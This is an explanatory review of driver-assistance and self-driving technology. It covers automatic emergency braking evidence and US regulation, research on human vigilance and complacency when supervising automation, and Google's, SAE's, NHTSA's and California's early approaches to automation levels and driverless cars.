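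The number of lives a system saves depends as much on the type of crash it prevents as on the percentage it prevents. Rear-end crashes were the most common kind in 1998, at about 1.8 million, but they caused only 1,570 deaths. Crashes in which a single vehicle left the road were about half as frequent and killed 13,000. As a rough illustration, preventing 36 per cent of those 13,000 deaths would save about 4,700 people a year, while halving deaths in rear-end crashes would save fewer than 800. The United States required stability control on new light vehicles from September 2011. Drivers also have much less to learn with stability control than they did with antilock brakes, because they don't have to use the pedal in a new way.

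Adding automatic braking to a warning appears to prevent more rear-end crashes than a warning alone. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crash rates for vehicles with and without these systems. Vehicles with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than similar vehicles with neither system, and vehicles with both did so 50 per cent less often.

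A much larger study shows that braking systems have since improved. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, published an analysis of vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in 2015 to 2017 models and by 52 per cent in 2021 to 2023 models, compared with vehicles that lacked it.

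Studies of this kind commonly measure exposure to traffic by how often cars are hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit the car in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the system hit the car in front only 500 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, researchers conclude that the system has halved the risk. This method accounts for differences in mileage, but it overstates the benefit if automatic braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind. Buyers who choose safety equipment may also drive more carefully, although statistical adjustments can remove some of that difference.

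Pedestrians have gained less. PARTS found only a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022) estimated that the systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but found no evidence of a benefit when the car was turning, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or on unlit roads at night, where drivers especially need help to see someone in time.

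Higher speeds also make the engineering harder. Under firm braking, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. The faster car therefore has to identify a stationary vehicle from four times as far away and start braking about two seconds before it would hit, instead of one. In that extra second, the driver might have steered around the obstacle, or it might have turned out to be harmless.

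Automatic braking can cause a crash if it activates when nothing is in the way. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report for lorry drivers, describes complaints that bridge shadows and guardrails on bends had set off the brakes. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints of false braking, and in some cases the lorry had stopped completely in its lane. Complaints can't show how often this happens, but the risk of false braking is why engineers can't simply make the system more sensitive.

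These results are for systems that help the driver for a few seconds, so they do not establish that continuous Level 2 assistance reduces crashes. The evidence for that is much weaker.

### The American rule on emergency braking

At the 1997 forum, NHTSA said it did not want to force carmakers to fit the new systems and preferred to work with them as partners. Congress overruled that preference in the case of emergency braking with the 2021 infrastructure law, which directed the agency to set minimum standards. NHTSA's resulting 2024 rule requires new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic braking that responds to both vehicles and pedestrians.

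Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is mainly about how well it must work. In the rule's tests, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Systems must also operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and up to 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

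Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The industry's main trade group then asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. It argued that avoiding all contact at 62 mph was unrealistic (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA separately delayed changes to the government's safety ratings, which inform buyers but do not decide whether a car may be sold. In September 2025, it postponed updated braking requirements and a new rating for pedestrian braking by one model year, to 2027, after carmakers complained that it had not published some of the test procedures (Shepardson, 2025).

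On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a two-year extension of the braking rule's deadlines in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The extension is legally still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its formal publication. Large carmakers would have until September 2031 to comply, instead of September 2029. Small manufacturers, and firms that finish or alter vehicles, would have until September 2032.

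NHTSA's main reason was that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, braking systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also feared that some cars would not meet the standard in time and could not legally be sold. It asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the requirements were practicable, so commenters could address more than the date.

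Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected the same day in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). In the passage that Perez quoted, the group called the extension "an unnecessary delay" that put all road users at further risk. It found the decision especially puzzling because the Department was speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

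That comparison is only partly fair. A government that trusts computers to drive might be expected to trust them to brake, but a driverless taxi can carry expensive sensors and stay on roads its operator has chosen, while the braking rule covers ordinary cars wherever people drive them. The test results support NHTSA's claim that current systems fall short, but they are weaker evidence that carmakers need until 2031, because companies had no legal duty to meet the standard in 2025 and a firm deadline is one reason to improve. The extension would delay safer new cars by two years if carmakers could comply by 2029, but if they could not, keeping the date would mostly keep some models off the market.

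## Research on people who monitor automation, from 1948 to road studies of drivers

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists studied radar operators and plant controllers doing the same kind of job as a driver who supervises a Level 2 car. In the earlier invented example, supervision made the car safer only if the driver caught more than nine in ten of the hazards that the system missed. Laboratory work since the 1940s suggests that people struggle to watch that closely, though studies on real roads have produced results more favorable to drivers.

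### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that could reveal German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies.

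Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock-like dial. Its hand moved in single steps, and the person watching had to report an occasional double step. In results he published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes.

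People also missed many signals before they had time to tire. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people detected between about 67 and 85 per cent of signals at the start. By the end, two of the three groups detected only slightly more than 50 per cent. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive, which is similar to a reminder in an owner's manual, had no effect.

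Researchers still disagree about what declines when a person misses more signals. The person may have become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Reluctance can be sensible, because when signals are rare, a doubtful one is probably not real. The person may also have stopped looking or be thinking about something else. In a car, a driver might similarly fail to make out a stopped vehicle, see it but wait to find out whether the car will brake, or be daydreaming.

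A road is a much more varied scene than a dial, so Mackworth's figures don't apply directly to driving. The National Academies chapter describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which performance barely declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. The evidence is more consistent that people detect common signals better than rare ones. If a driving system seldom makes mistakes, its supervisor will therefore find them especially hard to catch.

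### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's volunteers only had to report what they saw. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered operators who also have to take control. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also watch the automatic system and perhaps take over when it goes wrong.

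Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. The operator usually takes over because something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people most easily recall what they often use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

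The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in immediately must act on very little information.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If an alarm monitors the process instead, somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer was installed because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator.

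These problems get worse as the machine improves, because an operator who rarely has to intervene gets little practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on operator training. Other remedies included a period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and machines designed to fail obviously, so that a growing fault doesn't go unnoticed. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the machine must deal with it reliably by itself. If the machine can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

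That last condition is a problem for supervised automation, because in the earlier motorway example, a driver whose car misses the hazard has 1.7 seconds to start braking. But other parts of the argument apply less well to cars. Drivers who still steer and brake themselves on most trips get regular practice, and they can see the road directly, whereas a plant operator depends on instruments.

Bainbridge also criticised a common way of dividing work between people and machines. The best-known version is a list that Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951, reproduced in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020). In it, people's strengths are judgement and improvisation, and machines' strengths are speed and repetitive work. Bainbridge objected that when a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the parts left to the person can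 become harder. Her objection could apply to a Level 2 car, even though such a car might appear to combine the strengths of both.

### Experiments on complacency

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America suspected that people stop checking a machine when its performance never varies, even if that performance is mediocre. The group tested this with 24 adults on a computer flight simulation (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel supply, while an automatic system watched four gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant had up to ten seconds to catch it.

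Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The system always caught 14 of them for some participants and 9 for others. For a third group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all 11 later blocks the alternating group caught more of the faults that the automation missed. Its detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes to imitate a complete failure. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up.

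People whose system missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose system missed two. This suggests that the alternating group's advantage did not come simply from seeing more faults. But the study had only 24 people, divided among four arrangements, so the researchers could have overlooked a moderate difference.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. The gap in fault detection between systems of constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently with either system. They could evidently see the faults, but attended to the joystick and the fuel when they had to manage those too. This complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who have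 nothing else to do. A driver might suffer from complacency while using a phone and from the vigilance decrement after putting it away.

The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Even the better version of the laboratory system missed a fault every five minutes on average, making it much less reliable than anything a carmaker could sell. Parasuraman's group thought complacency could also be a problem with systems that were 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but the experiment did not test that.

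### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments that put 106 drivers in a car that worked almost perfectly. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised the car for half an hour before it failed to respond to an obstacle, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later examined the same 76 drives in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. A Volvo XC90 followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg, with a safety driver in the back seat helping to simulate the automation. The obstacle was either a rubbish bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. It was briefly visible from about 206 metres away, but the vehicle in front then hid it until changing lanes about three seconds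 before the Volvo would reach the obstacle. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

At 70 km/h, a car travels 60 metres in about three seconds. Under firm braking (7 metres per second squared) it needs 27 metres to stop, so a driver who chose to brake had about 1.7 seconds to begin. The driver could also steer around the obstacle.

The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, including that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane. Sixty of them had received detailed classroom training. The test leader also triggered dashboard reminders when drivers looked away for too long or too often. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed at a similar rate to the 46 who did not have to, and the two groups responded at similar times. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

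The drivers' expectations seem to explain the crashes better than their eyesight. Afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and everyone who crashed reported high trust in it. Some of the supervisors on the track seem to have thought much like a taxi passenger, who can watch a stopped car getting closer and do nothing because dealing with it is the taxi driver's job. But the supervisors were responsible for avoiding the obstacle.

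When members of the same research group studied where people had looked during the preceding half-hour, they found that 70 per cent of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. A habit of looking elsewhere was a warning sign, even though having eyes on the road at the last moment did not make a driver ready to act.

The drivers rated their trust after the event, so having just crashed may have affected their answers. Because all 76 were supervising the car, the experiment cannot show how many would have hit the obstacle while driving normally. The test also excluded help from automatic emergency braking.

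Keeping hands on the wheel can save time once a driver has decided to act. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people used a simulated Level 2 car that reached its limits in a bend, and none of them stayed in their lane. The researchers measured steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, which were longer because people had to get their hands back on the wheel. In Gothenburg, the bigger problem was that some drivers did not realise in time that they had to act.

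Supervision may also disturb the way people normally steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that the eyes guide the hands in ordinary driving, but no longer do so when the car steers. It cites an experiment in which people with automatic steering looked further ahead than people driving manually, then drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

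### What drivers do on ordinary roads

The best evidence that drivers can supervise well comes from *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out for NHTSA. The researchers lent 120 people cars fitted with cameras and other instruments for four weeks each. The participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automatic steering and speed control both on.

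Drivers did other things at the wheel, but the researchers found no link between those activities and the use of automation. When a car signaled its driver to intervene, the driver generally responded, and none of these signals led to a crash or near-crash. There were 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes in the whole study, and their rate was not statistically related to how much of the automation was on. A smaller study of longer drives had similar results.

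The findings look very different from those in Gothenburg, but the two studies tested different things.

| | Gothenburg test track | Virginia Tech road study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 120 |
| Time with the car | One drive of about 30 minutes | Four weeks each |
| Hazard | A rubbish bag or a dummy car in the lane, which the test car ignored | Whatever happened on the road |
| Warning | None | Researchers studied responses to the car's requests |
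| Main result | 21 people hit the obstacle | No link between automation and crashes or near-crashes |

The warning is probably the most important difference. A driver who responds promptly to an alert may still miss a hazard that the car has failed to detect. Most road driving does not test for this, and a road study can run for months without a stationary vehicle suddenly appearing in front of an inattentive driver. In the Gothenburg study, every driver faced something similar. The track results are therefore more informative about rare failures that come without a warning, and the road results about how people behave the rest of the time.

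The road study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on safety. If automation made no difference, about 23 of the 71 crashes and near-crashes would have occurred in the miles with both features on. Chance alone could easily move that number up or down by seven or eight, so the study could have missed a one-third increase in the rate. The participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

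Four weeks may be too short for a driver's habits to settle. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has gathered a longer record of people using partly automated cars, covering 122 participants and 511,000 miles (Wang and Zhou, 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*). On average, each participant drove more than twice as far as those in the Virginia Tech study.

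Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 short clips from 364 drivers, each centred on the moment when the assistance switched off. They examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following traffic. In 65.6 per cent of these takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so many drivers were evidently intervening on their own initiative. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off.

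Taking control did not immediately make the situation safer. The researchers measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

This does not necessarily mean that people drove badly, because even a driver who reacts promptly needs time to stop the gap from closing. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. If the driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the car ahead keeps a constant speed, then after one second the gap is 21 metres, the closing speed is 8 metres a second, and the time to collision has fallen to 2.6 seconds. The time to collision starts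 to rise immediately only if the driver's deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which here is 3.3 metres per second squared.

The clips also include cases where the driver appears to have made up for a weakness in the system. In 97 of the 749 safety-critical events Wang and Zhou reviewed, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the system's recorded data. These cases support keeping a person involved, but they can't show how often people fail to step in, because every clip begins with the driver taking over or the system switching off. If a driver missed a hazard and the system stayed on, there would be no clip. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who had added openpilot, a driver-assistance system, to their own cars and who may be more interested in the technology than most motorists.

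### Designs that keep the driver driving

If drivers have difficulty monitoring the automation, one answer is to give them more to do. Banks, Shaw and Large argue in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that designers have an ethical duty to consider how partial automation affects its users, and that the driver must stay involved at all times. They warn that drivers could otherwise be left accountable for a car they barely control.

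Designers could reverse the usual roles and have the machine monitor the person's driving. *Adaptive automation* describes a "backup" design in which the car takes control only if its sensors detect that the driver is distracted. This resembles the crash avoidance systems described earlier, but it responds to the driver's state, perhaps before a crash is close. Its safety would depend on whether the car can detect distraction reliably and handle the driving while the driver looks away.

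In another approach, *haptic shared control*, the driver and the computer both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can feel how the computer is steering and correct it continuously. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time, and the driver takes over by turning the wheel firmly enough.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people each did four runs with each type of control, overtaking slower traffic on a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. At some point in every run, the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

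People reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with shared control, a large difference. Their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer by a more modest 0.35 standard deviations, and they needed less force on the wheel. Results for comfort and cooperation were more mixed, as some participants felt that shared control helped them work with the car, while others disliked it when the wheel pushed against them. The two designs did not clearly differ in how much the driver and the computer steered against each other.

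The advantage in reaction time may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they counted a response when the driver's force began to oppose the computer's, but with traded control they counted it when the driver gained authority over the steering. The difference in time to collision doesn't depend on those definitions, so it is better evidence of a practical benefit.

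Shared control also requires more of drivers than the hands-on rule in Gothenburg did, which may explain why only shared control helped. Drivers can follow a hands-on rule by resting a hand on the wheel while the car steers. Under shared control they keep steering, which could preserve some of the link between eyes and hands.

George and colleagues treated their results as preliminary because they had tested only 24 people, aged 23 to 36 and all from a university community. They had also used simple versions of both designs, without the warnings that a real car might give. Participants knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. They never had half an hour of faultless driving in which to become complacent, so the experiment does not show whether sharing the wheel would keep a driver ready for a failure that happens once in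 several months.

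## The choice between gradual assistance and removing the driver, 2009 to 2016

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, when carmakers were already selling features that controlled speed or helped with steering. Most carmakers planned to add more such features, model by model, with a driver always present. Google at first tried something similar, but by January 2016 the head of its self-driving project, John Krafcik, was telling the Detroit motor show that the industry needed "nothing short of full autonomy". Tesla and General Motors were starting with partial automation and planned to upgrade it over time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report*.

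Neither the carmakers nor Google had a computer that could drive everywhere. The carmakers relied on a person to do whatever the computer could not, and Google restricted where the car went.

### Google's test on its own employees

In the autumn of 2012, Google let staff volunteers from outside the project team use its Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they were on camera. This arrangement was a form of supervised automation, though the term was not yet standard.

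Google's self-driving car project, later named Waymo, described the results in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), part of its monthly report for October 2015 (Fortune, 2015). All the volunteers said the system made their commute less tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they did not pay attention as they had promised. At 65 mph (105 km/h), one man turned around to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone.

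Google inferred from this that people trust a system very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to move in and out of the task of driving. That fits the laboratory research on complacency, but Google's account is closer to an anecdote than a study. Google did not report how many people took part, how often they looked away or whether anyone missed a hazard, and it did not compare them with the same people driving for themselves. Google published the account three years after the test, when California was deciding whether cars like Google's would need a driver.

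Google had considered features to keep drivers engaged, and cited two outside studies to show how hard that would be. In a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In an NHTSA study, some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, in which time a car at 65 mph travels nearly 500 metres. Google's employees had to notice problems without an alert, but the studies were evidence against relying on people either to do that or to respond to alerts.

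Google could have dealt with drivers' inattention without removing the steering wheel, by building a car that drove itself on freeways, needed no watching and stopped safely if nobody took over at the exit. It went further for a separate reason, to serve people who cannot drive. It also guessed that getting bored people to pay attention was "probably just as hard" as getting a car to drive itself, though nobody could check this in 2015.

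### "Something everywhere" and "everything somewhere"

The names for the two strategies come from *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank. Its main authors were Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, and Joakim Svensson of Volvo Group. Under "something everywhere", carmakers gradually automate more of the driving in ordinary cars, which can go anywhere because a person is there to help. Under "everything somewhere", a company removes the driver from the start, but only in places where the vehicle can drive without one. In one of the report's examples, the vehicle first follows a carefully mapped route on a company campus, at low speed and in good weather. The developer then adds a few local streets, other towns and eventually faster roads.

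The best argument for the gradual strategy is that it can help many people soon. Suppose every car has a feature that prevents 10 per cent of crashes, while a driverless service prevents 80 per cent but carries only 1 per cent of traffic. The service would prevent 0.8 per cent of all crashes, and would need to carry an eighth of all traffic to match the feature. A new feature takes years to spread through the cars on the road, but a carmaker can start selling it long before a driverless taxi is ready.

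Ordinary cars could also collect data much faster than a test fleet. Google's test fleet drove 370,000 miles in 11 months of 2015, while a million ordinary cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would cover 10 billion miles in a year. Over that distance, a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles would come up about 1,000 times.

The cost advantage is less clear. Someone already buying a car pays only for the extra equipment, which can be cheaper if the driver makes up for its weaknesses. However, the International Transport Forum expected wealthy people and fleet operators to buy such cars first, and thought that shared driverless vehicles might reach people who could not afford a car.

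Google's records supported keeping a human driver for rare cases. Its test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in the period covered by a report to California, according to Fortune (2016). Google replayed each case in a simulator and concluded that the car would have touched something in 13 of them if the driver had not stepped in, including traffic cones in two. Its software would have been at fault in 10. Only five of the 13 occurred in 2015, when the cars drove 370,000 miles, or one every 74,000 miles. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would go about six years between such incidents, but a fleet of 100,000 would have about 16,000 a year.

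These were professional test drivers, so commuters might not do as well. People also seem to step in more often than they need to, since the car would not have touched anything in the other 56 cases.

The case for removing the driver rests on how commuters behave. If a car never needs help, commuters who have looked away from the road don't have to make sense of a problem at high speed, and trusting the car completely is no longer a mistake. The International Transport Forum said that the industry had not satisfactorily solved the problems of returning control to a driver, and that fully self-driving cars would not face them. Engineers must make these cars handle everything they meet, but can start on roads where this is easier.

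A car that needs a driver is no use to someone who cannot drive and has to travel alone. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in a Google car in 2012 with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed car park. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) recounts his first trip alone on public roads, in the autumn of 2015. He could not have made that trip in a car with only driver assistance, although one ride on a sunny morning is not evidence of safety.

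The arguments for gradual assistance and for removing the driver are easier to reconcile than the companies' rivalry made them seem. Automatic emergency braking helps someone who is already driving and involves no handover, so a country could encourage both it and driverless taxis. The main disagreement was over cars that do most of the driving but still need a person.

### How the levels were written

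Between 2010 and 2014, groups in Germany and the United States drew up scales of automation. Each group had to decide what a driver could reasonably do.

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) wanted to find out which kinds of automation German law allowed. In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, its project group, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, sorted systems by the duties they left to the driver. The scheme, published in 2012, named its categories but did not number them. Under "partial automation", the driver had to watch constantly, which German road law already required. Under "high automation", the driver could look away and would have enough warning to take over. Letting the driver look away conflicted with the law. Gasser and colleagues reasoned that people who are not watching the road cannot decide whether to intervene, so in legal terms no human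 is acting. Under "full automation", the car would stop by itself if the driver did not respond.

The German group assumed that a supervising driver would watch the road and understand the system's limits. It expected people to buy partial automation mainly for comfort, and thought that less stressed drivers might be safer. Google's commuters were more comfortable, but they stopped watching the road. The group did list people's ability to monitor automation among the subjects that needed research.

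NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, from May 2013, defined levels of automation from 0 to 4. At Level 2, the system could give up control without warning, so the driver had to be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver would get a "sufficiently comfortable transition time", but NHTSA did not specify how many seconds that meant. At Level 4, the driver would provide a destination and do nothing else for the whole trip. NHTSA knew of no Level 4 systems, and its press release listed Google's car as an example of Level 3.

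In 2014, SAE International published the first edition of J3016, which defined six levels of automation. Google was working toward SAE's Level 4, which had no exact equivalent on NHTSA's scale. The three scales match roughly as follows.

| What the person must do | BASt, 2012 | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, while the car controls either steering or speed | Assisted | 1 | 1 (driver assistance) |
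| Watch the road and correct the car | Partial automation | 2 | 2 (partial automation) |
| Take over when asked | High automation | 3 | 3 (conditional automation) |
| Nothing, in set conditions | Full automation | 3 or 4, depending on whether the system can complete the trip | 4 (high automation) |
| Nothing, wherever a person could drive | No equivalent | 4 | 5 (full automation) |

The names could mislead anyone who read more than one scheme, because a "highly automated" car needed a person to take over under the German scheme but not under the American one.

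A common criticism of numbered levels is that readers may take them as a sequence and conclude that the industry must sell cars that depend on a half-attentive person before it can sell any that don't. Some of the people writing the scales did think this way. Gasser and colleagues wrote that nobody could develop the higher levels without first developing partial and high automation, because skipping them would cost too much and each level built on the sensors of the one before. NHTSA called automation a "continuum" and described crash avoidance systems as building blocks for a possible driverless car.

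SAE's committee, by contrast, said in a statement that the International Transport Forum reprinted that the levels implied "no particular order of market introduction". By 2015, driverless lorries were working in some open-air mines, driverless vehicles were moving containers in ports, and slow driverless shuttles were running on fixed routes. These examples supported the committee's view, because none had depended on motorists first buying Level 3 cars.

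Gasser and colleagues had identified part of the reason, which is that a slow vehicle can stop sooner and so is easier to bring to a safe state. But their main examples were all motorway systems working over the same range of speeds. Only the driver's duties changed from one level to the next, which made automation look like a series of steps.

SAE was right that its levels did not prescribe an order, but they described the carmakers' strategy better than Google's. Each step in the carmakers' "something everywhere" approach gives the car more of the work and usually raises its level. A driverless service starts at Level 4 and expands to more roads, speeds and weather conditions, but it stays at Level 4 until it can drive wherever a person could.

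### California's draft rule

In its 2013 policy, NHTSA advised states not to let the public use self-driving vehicles yet. It said that any state that did so anyway should at least require a licensed driver in the driver's seat. A 2012 California law had already required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for autonomous vehicles with or without a driver inside. The DMV started with rules for testing, which allowed companies to test on public roads from September 2014 but required a driver in the car.

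On 16 December 2015 the California DMV proposed rules for the public use of autonomous vehicles (*Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations*, 2015). The operator would need a driving licence and a special certificate, and would be responsible for traffic violations. The operator would also have to monitor the vehicle at all times and be able to take control immediately. The draft excluded vehicles that could run without a driver. Korosec (2015) reports in *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules* that it also prohibited driverless cars with no steering wheel or brake pedal.

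The DMV wanted the driver as a safeguard, and said that manufacturers needed more experience testing driverless vehicles on public roads before the public could use them. This caution about a new technology was reasonable, but companies could not gain that experience in California while the DMV's own testing rules required a driver. The DMV promised to deal with driverless vehicles in later rules.

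The draft would also have required users to watch their cars for the whole journey, even if the cars were designed to need no supervision. Chris Urmson, then the director of Google's project, cited the company's testing as evidence against relying on drivers (Stark, *Google's Chris Urmson Blogs at California's DMV*). He called the draft "perplexing" and objected that it shut out people who cannot drive (Fortune, 2016). Alex Padilla, who wrote the 2012 law and was by then California's Secretary of State, wanted fully autonomous vehicles on the roads "sooner rather than later" (California Secretary of State, *Secretary of State Padilla Issues Statement on Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2015).

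In the DMV's favour, the arrangement was provisional. Permits would last three years, and manufacturers could lease the cars but not sell them and would report on safety every month. A person at the wheel might also have caught some failures, as Google's test drivers had. But the DMV relied on a driver who could take over immediately, and Google's employees had not stayed ready to do that, even though they had signed a promise and there was a camera in the car.

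### The computer as "driver"

A month before the California draft, Google asked NHTSA how federal safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat rules mentioning a driver as irrelevant, or count either the software or whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

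In a reply dated 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) said that the driver was the self-driving system. It reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

This did not make the car legal to sell. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA enforces the standards by testing, so it would not accept that a car complied without a way to check. Some standards also mentioned parts of the human body. The letter went through the standards one by one, with results like these.

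| What the standard required | NHTSA's answer for Google's car |
|---|---|
| A tyre label on the driver's side | Google could put the label on the left, as usual |
| Controls that the driver can operate | The software counted as the driver, but NHTSA had no test for whether it could operate them |
| A view behind the car for the driver | The information could go to the software, but NHTSA had no test for whether it was good enough |
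| Brakes worked by a foot control | The design did not comply, since it had no foot control |
| Headlamps switched by the driver's hand or foot | Counting the software as the driver did not satisfy the wording |
| Stability control that passes tests based on the angle of the steering wheel | Google could not certify a car without a steering wheel |

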